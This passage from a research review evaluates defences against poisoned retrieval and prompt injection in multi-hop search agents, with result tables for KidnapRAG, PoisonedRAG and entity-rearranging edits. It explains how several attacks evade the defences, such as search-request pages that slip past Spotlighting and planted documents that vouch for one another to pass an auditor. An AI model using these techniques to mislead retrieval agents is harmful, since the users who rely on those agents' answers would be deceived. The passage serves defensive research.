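Choi and colleagues applied three defenses at every step of the ReAct and WebThinker agents. The Sandwich defense repeats the user's task after the retrieved text. Spotlighting marks the retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. RAGDefender runs after each search and tries to filter out planted passages. Each table cell gives the share of questions answered correctly, followed by the share on which the attacker's phrase appeared. Each row covers 100 questions.

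| Question set and model | Correct, no attack | KidnapRAG, no defense | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 20% / 39% | 27% / 28% | 24% / 28% | 26% / 47% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 20% / 64% | 16% / 66% | 11% / 22% | 41% / 40% |
| HotpotQA, QwQ 32B | 71% | 35% / 51% | 57% / 18% | 57% / 17% | 67% / 10% |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 68% | 46% / 23% | 43% / 14% | 46% / 20% | 54% / 4% |
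| MuSiQue, Qwen2.5 32B | 32% | 8% / 66% | 14% / 36% | 6% / 43% | 4% / 74% |
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 1% / 78% | 1% / 84% | 5% / 13% | 4% / 74% |
| MuSiQue, QwQ 32B | 23% | 7% / 57% | 7% / 37% | 10% / 26% | 12% / 0% |
| MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 17% | 8% / 53% | 5% / 39% | 6% / 36% | 7% / 14% |

No defense worked for every model, though some of the improvements were large. With QwQ on HotpotQA, RAGDefender cut the attack's success from 51% to 10% and brought accuracy to within four points of the score without an attack. On MuSiQue, it stopped QwQ from printing the phrase at all. But RAGDefender made Qwen more likely to print the phrase on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the Sandwich defense did the same with Llama on all three sets.

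The defenses also suppressed the phrase much more than they restored accuracy. Averaged over the eight rows, the phrase appeared in 54% of answers without a defense, 40% with Sandwich, 26% with Spotlighting and 33% with RAGDefender. Accuracy was 18% without a defense, 21% with Sandwich, 21% with Spotlighting and 27% with RAGDefender, compared with 49% when there was no attack. With Llama on HotpotQA, Spotlighting cut the attack's success by about two thirds, but accuracy fell from 20% to 11%. Accuracy presumably stayed low because the bait had already drawn the agent away from the question.

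The prompts worked much better against a single planted command than against KidnapRAG. Before Spotlighting, a command falsely stating that the agent's task was complete nearly matched KidnapRAG on Qwen, with success rates of 35%, 61% and 53% on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Spotlighting cut these rates to 4%, 5% and 7%, while KidnapRAG still succeeded 28%, 43% and 32% of the time. One plausible reason is that most of KidnapRAG's pages only request another search. Searching is part of the agent's normal work, so it may not apply a warning about instructions in retrieved text to these requests.

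A general content filter did no better against KidnapRAG. Choi and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on Qwen's reasoning up to the point where the model retrieved the attacker's final demand. The tool flagged at least 92% of the runs for five older attacks but none of the runs for KidnapRAG.

None of the three defenses helped much against false evidence. PoisonedRAG cut the four models' average accuracy on HotpotQA from about 70% to 55%, and with the defenses it was between 56% and 58%. The two prompts address commands, which PoisonedRAG doesn't use. RAGDefender's failure is more surprising because it is designed to remove false passages. Choi and colleagues don't report which passages it removed at each step, so it could have failed by missing planted text or by deleting genuine text.

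The reported results also don't include accuracy with a defense running and nothing planted, which would measure false alarms directly. The older planted commands give a rough substitute, because QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 mostly ignored them. Averaged over the two models and four of those attacks, accuracy with RAGDefender stayed at about 70% on HotpotQA but fell from 20% to 17% on MuSiQue and from 55% to 47% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The two prompts, which delete nothing, lowered it by at most two points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

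## Defenses that check the chain of evidence

The filters and warning prompts described so far judge whole passages. But the next search depends on the one entity that the model takes from those passages, and a wrong choice misdirects that search before the system writes any answer. Several systems published in 2026 try to protect the choice of entity. Some alter or score the evidence before the model chooses, and others inspect the choice afterwards.

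### Removing emphasis before the model reads

Salience Normalization is the defense that Zhou and colleagues built against their own attack, in which an editor rearranges true statements so that the agent picks the wrong entity. A short program rewrites every retrieved page before the model sees it, in five steps:

1. It splits the page into single sentences.
2. It shuffles the sentences. The order depends on the page and the question, so the same question always produces the same order.
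3. It removes headings, bold type and lists, and turns the fields of an infobox into plain sentences.
4. It deletes words of certainty or doubt, such as "definitively" and "reportedly", using a list of 40 entries.
5. It weakens wording that assigns a role, using 22 patterns. "Is the primary subsidiary of" becomes "is a subsidiary of". A sentence with at least two more such patterns than the page's median sentence also loses its superlatives and gains a note that the entity is one of several.

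On the edited Pradaxa page, the program would move the sentence about warfarin and vitamin K from the top and remove its bold type. It would also move the sentence about idarucizumab out of the block at the bottom. It would keep the added sentence that connects Pradaxa with warfarin, because it does not delete facts.

The researchers tested the defense on the same 144 questions, with GPT-5.1 in the same loop of reasoning and searching. The defense reduced the number of questions on which the agent searched for a wrong entity after reading an edited page from 120 (83.3%) to 22 (15.3%). With nothing edited, it also reduced the number of correct answers from 144 to 136 (5.6 percentage points), so the shuffled text may itself have caused some of the 22 wrong searches. The program takes less than 50 milliseconds per page and doesn't call a language model.

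An attacker who knew the word lists and the shuffling method succeeded on 23.6% of questions, mostly by phrasing the link between the decoy and the question in ways the patterns miss. This is probably a better estimate than the 15.3% for the original attack. The same research group wrote that attack and the defense, and the phrases the attack adds, such as "undeniably" and "in some accounts", are on the list of words that the defense deletes. The role patterns also cover the benchmark's relations, which are parent companies, stock exchanges and manufacturers. Zhou and colleagues estimate that an expert would need two to four more hours to adapt the lists to a new subject, but they don't test the defense on one.

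Removing the steps one at a time showed that the fifth was the most useful. The attack succeeded on 36.1% of questions without it, 27.8% without shuffling, 24.3% without the removal of formatting, 22.2% without the splitting and 18.1% without the deletion of certainty words. But the fifth step also changes what sentences mean. For instance, it turns "sole manufacturer" into "manufacturer", which would spoil a question that depends on there being only one. Shuffling carries a different risk because it separates pronouns from the names they refer to. The reader can usually guess the name on a page about a single company, but a page that compares several companies could become ambiguous.

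The defense does not protect against a false bridge. A planted page that places the 1971 Cowboys at the University of Tulsa would still contain that claim after all five steps.

### Why instruction guards, fact checks and voting barely helped

Zhou and colleagues compared their program with six other defenses on the same questions. The table gives the share of questions on which the agent searched for a wrong entity after reading an edited page, and the agent's accuracy when no pages were edited.

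| Defense | Wrong entity after edits | Correct, no edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 100% |
| Classifier that drops pages containing instructions | 82.6% | 100% |
| XML isolation of the retrieved text | 81.2% | 100% |
| Fact check of each page by GPT-5.1 | 83.0% | 100% |
| Majority of three runs | 75.7% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrasing each page | 50.7% | 88.9% |
| Summarizing each page | 39.6% | 77.8% |
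| Salience Normalization | 15.3% | 94.4% |
| Salience Normalization, informed attacker | 23.6% | 94.4% |

The first two defenses look for commands or try to neutralize them, and the edited pages contain none. In the fact check, GPT-5.1 rated each page for unsupported claims and dropped the worst pages. This failed because every claim on the edited page was true. The agent wrongly concluded from the page that Pradaxa's active ingredient is warfarin, but that statement does not appear in the text, so a fact checker would have to examine the agent's conclusion to find the error.

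Voting depends on the errors being scattered. If each run picks the wrong entity with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of three runs do so is

3p² − 2p³

This is about 0.22 at p = 0.3, where voting helps, and about 0.90 at p = 0.8, where voting hurts. The attacker's edits push the agent toward the wrong entity in most runs, and three runs that read the same page usually make the same mistake. The measured drop of 7.6 points is small, but it suggests that the agent was close to undecided on some questions.

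Paraphrasing and summarizing worked better because they happen to remove much of the emphasis along with the original wording. They also lose facts and need a model call for every page. Zhou and colleagues report results against an informed attacker only for their own defense, so the figures for rewriting may not hold against an attacker who expects it.

### Scoring single facts and chaining the reliable ones

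Defending against a false bridge requires judging individual claims. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores single facts instead of documents, on the grounds that a planted document usually mixes one lie with many true statements.

A language model breaks each document into facts of the form subject, relation, object. A second model uses its own knowledge to rate each fact from 0 to 10, considering whether the subject and object exist and then whether the relation between them holds. In the example the researchers give the model, Albert Einstein and the Nobel Prize in Physics are both real, but the claim that he was its first recipient scores 0. False bridges have the same form. For example, the Cowboys and the University of Tulsa both exist, and only the link between them is false.

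At each hop, the system ranks the facts by

reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

where relevance is the similarity between the fact and the current query, and α is 0.4. A model then picks the fact that best continues the chain, or decides that the chain is complete. The chain so far becomes part of the next query. The system keeps several chains at once, ranked by the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each choice, and writes its answer from the best five.

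Each question comes with its own 10 or 20 documents and the system never searches a larger corpus, so this is multi-step reasoning over a fixed set of documents. Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of the three multi-hop datasets and had a language model write documents that argue for a wrong answer. The table shows the share of MuSiQue answers that matched the reference exactly. In the fourth column, the researchers fixed the credibility scores in advance, at 10 for Wikipedia documents and 1 for planted ones. In the last column, the scoring model assigned the scores.

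| Model writing the answer | Ordinary retrieval, nothing planted | Ordinary retrieval, one planted document | ReliableRAG, scores fixed by source | ReliableRAG, scores from a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 3.3% | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 17.4% | 10.4% | 30.3% | 19.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.0% | 8.2% | 28.9% | 18.3% |

Only the last column describes something a real system could do. Accuracy there returns to slightly above that of ordinary retrieval with nothing planted, a good result for models of this size. But part of the gain evidently comes from building chains of facts, which also helps with plain multi-hop questions: with fixed scores, ReliableRAG beats ordinary retrieval on clean documents by 10 to 14 points. Jiang and colleagues give no score for ReliableRAG with nothing planted, which would have separated this benefit from the defense against planted text.

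They also raised the number of planted documents per question to as many as three, all supporting the same wrong answer. They report that ReliableRAG's accuracy hardly fell, and that when a model assigned the scores, its MuSiQue result stayed stable while those of rival defenses dropped substantially. This stability is plausible because a score from a model's memory doesn't rise when a claim appears three times. With fixed scores, stability is almost guaranteed, since each added planted document also gets a 1.

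The scoring model is the weak point. It separated planted documents from Wikipedia pages with an AUC of 0.86, but its AUC for single facts was 0.67, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The lower figure understates its performance, because a true statement in a planted document counts as an error if the model rates it highly. Even so, the gap of about 10 points between the last two columns shows how much accuracy depends on good scores. A second version of ReliableRAG, which gives the answering model the source documents behind the chosen facts, also depends on them. With Llama 3 8B on MuSiQue, it did better than the facts alone when the scores were fixed (30.9% against 29.1%) and worse when they came from a model (17.6% against 19.5%), presumably because one overrated fact is enough to bring back the whole planted document.

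For the Cowboys question, the method rates the right claim, the link to Tulsa, before the system looks up Tulsa's founding year. Like any check against a model's memory, it is weaker on obscure links such as Tokarev's employer. The checks require no extra searches, but a model has to rate every fact in every document. Jiang and colleagues do this before any question arrives, which suits a company's archive but is impractical for the open web.

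### Keeping retrieved text away from the writer

In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that tells the model to look for contradictions among its sources and ignore suspicious ones. On two single-hop datasets, the prompt lowered the share of answers that endorsed the planted claim only from 34% to 24%. They describe the model flagging contradictions in its reasoning and then endorsing the claim anyway. Their remedy is to keep the component that writes the answer from reading any retrieved document.

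One defense divides the work among four agents. An extractor reduces the documents to short records, each with an entity, a relation, an object and a source. An auditor compares the records. A gate decides whether the surviving records are enough to answer the question, and a synthesizer writes the answer from those records alone. Persuasive wording in a planted passage therefore never reaches the synthesizer, though the passage's claim can.

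The auditor computes a risk for each claim:

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence measures how much the answer changes if the claim is missing. Support is the share of claims about the same entity in other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim with a risk above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support has a risk of 0.9 and fails, but if half of the other claims agree with it, its risk is 0.45 and it passes.

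This rule would stop a lone planted page about the Cowboys and Tulsa, but it could also reject true facts. Often only one retrieved page states a genuine bridge fact, and the answer depends heavily on it, so it looks as risky as a false one. If the search returns one genuine season page and one planted page, the auditor may reject both links, and the system would then refuse to answer.

Yu and colleagues tested 50 questions from each of five datasets, with one search per question and ten retrieved documents. The planted claim succeeded on an average of 2.1% of questions, compared with 27.5% for an undefended system. On HotpotQA, the only multi-hop dataset, it never succeeded against the defended system, compared with 28.6% for the undefended one. But the defended system answered only 40% of the HotpotQA questions when nothing was planted, the lowest share of any dataset. Yu and colleagues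 attribute this to the extractor, which reads documents one at a time and so can't record an inference that spans two of them. The auditor also treats single-source claims as less reliable, which could be a second cause.

Across all five sets, the defended system answered 60% of clean questions. It was right on about 49% of all questions, compared with about 53% for the undefended system, so the defense mainly replaced wrong answers with refusals. That may be valuable in a medical or financial setting.

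The ablation doesn't fit the paper's main argument very well. Without the auditor, the attack's success rose to 41% on average, higher than the 27.5% for a system with no defense at all. The two experiments aren't perfectly comparable, because the complete system scored 6% in one and 2.1% in the other. Still, hiding the documents from the writer doesn't seem to protect it much unless something also judges the claims, and a bare record may even look more certain than the passage it came from.

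Planted documents can fool the auditor by supporting one another. Their claims passed the audit 70.3% of the time, and 63.3% also got through the gate. Claims that only imitated the form of genuine ones passed the audit 31.5% of the time. An attacker who controls several of the retrieved documents can supply the support that the formula checks for. On the SciFact dataset, adding a check against the model's own knowledge cut the success rate of these coordinated attacks from 46.9% to 26.5%. Results on SciFact also varied a lot between samples of questions, from 2.0% to 26.5%, so the average of 2.1% deserves some caution.

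The system makes three or four model calls per question, takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary retrieval and costs 2.8 times as much. Running it at every hop of a three-hop chain would need 9 to 12 calls. Splitting a question into hops would remove the problem of inferences that span documents, but refusals would accumulate across hops. The system answered half of the clean, single-hop questions from Natural Questions. If it answered at the same rate on each hop and refusals were independent, it would complete a quarter of two-hop chains.

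### Step checks made for ordinary errors

Other researchers check every step of a chain because models make mistakes without any help from an attacker. Ling, Xu and Sun (2026), in *THOR*, a system whose design borrows from theories of brain rhythms, write a plan that lists a sub-question for each hop, the entity to search from and the type of answer to expect. After each search, the system makes three checks:

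- The retrieved evidence names the entity that the search started from.
- The sub-answer has the expected type, such as a college or a year.
- The evidence supports the sub-answer.

If the evidence doesn't name the entity, the system searches again with a better query. If another check fails, it rewrites the sub-question. After three failed attempts, it goes back to the user's question and revises the plan, including earlier hops. With GPT-3.5, THOR answered 48.5% of MuSiQue questions exactly right, compared with 14.1% for a single search. Removing the planning component lowered accuracy by 20.1 points, the largest drop for any part, and Ling and colleagues report that removing the checks also lowered it substantially.

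These comparisons use the ordinary benchmarks, with no attacker, and judging by how the checks work, they would probably do little against a planted bridge. A page claiming that the 1971 Cowboys played for Tulsa passes all three checks because it names the Cowboys, offers a college, and explicitly supports the sub-answer. The next search also succeeds, because Tulsa does have a founding year, so nothing prompts the system to revise its plan. An attacker can tailor the page to be a better match than the genuine one.

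The checks are more promising against the edited Pradaxa page. The agent's sub-answer, warfarin, has the right type, but the page never says that Pradaxa contains warfarin, so the sub-answer should fail the third check. It might still pass, because the model making the check reads the same edited page as the agent.

In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) move the checking into training. They took 2,000 multi-hop questions, generated 16 attempts at each, and had a large model mark every step as right or wrong and explain why. To be marked right, a step had to be logically sound and the retrieved documents had to support its claims. The researchers then trained a smaller judge on these labels, used it to find pairs of better and worse steps, and trained the answering model to prefer the better ones. The finished system answers questions with a single model and no separate checker.

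Earlier training methods scored each step by whether the final answer was correct, which rewards a model for reaching the right year through the wrong college. The judge penalizes such lucky steps. Exact match averaged 34.5% over five question sets, versus 32.7% for the same training without the judge. The gain was only 0.2 points on MuSiQue, from 12.3% to 12.5%, so the benefit isn't obvious on the dataset with the longest chains.

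Kim and colleagues ran these tests on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with no planted text. Their judge gives credit for support in the retrieved documents, which a planted page provides. As with the decoy training of 2019, the resulting model may be easier to mislead with a false bridge, though the experiments don't settle this.

### Checking a bridge before searching for it

The remaining proposals apply directly to the bridge entity, and none of the systems above tests them in this form. The number of searches they require is easy to calculate. A three-hop question has two bridges and needs three searches if the system makes one per hop.

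| Check | Searches for three hops | When it loses a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Never |
| Keep two candidate bridges | 5 | The two chains disagree and nothing decides between them |
| Require a second source for each bridge | 5 | Only one genuine page states the link |
| Look up each link from the other end | 5 | The bridge's own pages don't mention the earlier entity |
| Compare each query with the question | 3 | A correct query looks unrelated to the question |

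When sources conflict, a system that keeps two candidates doesn't have to choose between them right away. In the Cowboys case, it would follow both Oklahoma State and Tulsa and retrieve both 1890 and 1894, so the conflict would still be visible when the model writes its answer. The count of five searches assumes that the system keeps only the two best chains after each hop. If every chain branched and none were dropped, it would need seven.

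That doesn't tell the model which college is right. If it refuses whenever the chains disagree, the attacker can't make it answer 1894 but can still stop it from answering. An attacker could also plant two false colleges to fill both places. For questions that really have two answers, such as AXA's stock exchange, following both would be an improvement. ReliableRAG comes closest to testing the idea. With fixed scores and Llama 3 8B, Jiang and colleagues found that removing its entire chain-building step lowered performance on MuSiQue by about 5 points, but this doesn't show how much the alternative chains contributed.

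Requiring a second source is stronger against a single planted page. No genuine page says that the Cowboys played for Tulsa, so the false bridge would fail the check. The rule also helps against rearranged true statements if it applies to the link itself, since a second, unedited page about Pradaxa would name dabigatran. However, a confirming search for "1971 Cowboys Tulsa" favors the attacker's other pages, while a reworded version of the original sub-question gives genuine pages a fair chance of appearing.

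Requiring a second source for each link loses some answers. If the system finds a second genuine source for 80% of true links, it would keep 64% of the answers it would otherwise have given to questions with two bridges, assuming the two events are independent. The Cowboys link would probably have a second source, since many pages connect the team with its university, but the link to Tokarev's employer might not. The harder problem is establishing that two sources are independent. The results for Cordon-MAS show what happens when an attacker supplies the agreeing sources. Separate websites are weak evidence of separate authors, and two honest sites may have copied the same mistake.

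Zhou and colleagues suggest verifying bindings in the middle of a chain but do not test this. One way is to look up the link from the other end. After the system accepts Tulsa, it would search for Tulsa's football team in 1971 and find the Golden Hurricane, which contradicts the planted page. This adds one search per bridge and reaches pages that the attacker may not have thought to imitate. It fails against an invented college, because the attacker controls every page about it. It would also reject some true links, since a long history of Moscow State University may not mention Tokarev.

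Comparing each query with the original question adds the least overhead of any check because it requires no extra searches. Two versions have been tried on research agents. FORGE's reminder of the original topic helped, but the similarity filter that Luo and colleagues tested did not.

A similarity score is a weak check on the queries in a chain of lookups. The correct query for the Tokarev question is for the founding date of Moscow State University, but the question never mentions Moscow. Any other university would score about as well, so a threshold strict enough to exclude a wrong one would often exclude the right one too. A search for the founding date of the University of Tulsa, for example, would pass easily because the user asked for the founding date of a college. The check should work better against the invented topics of KidnapRAG.
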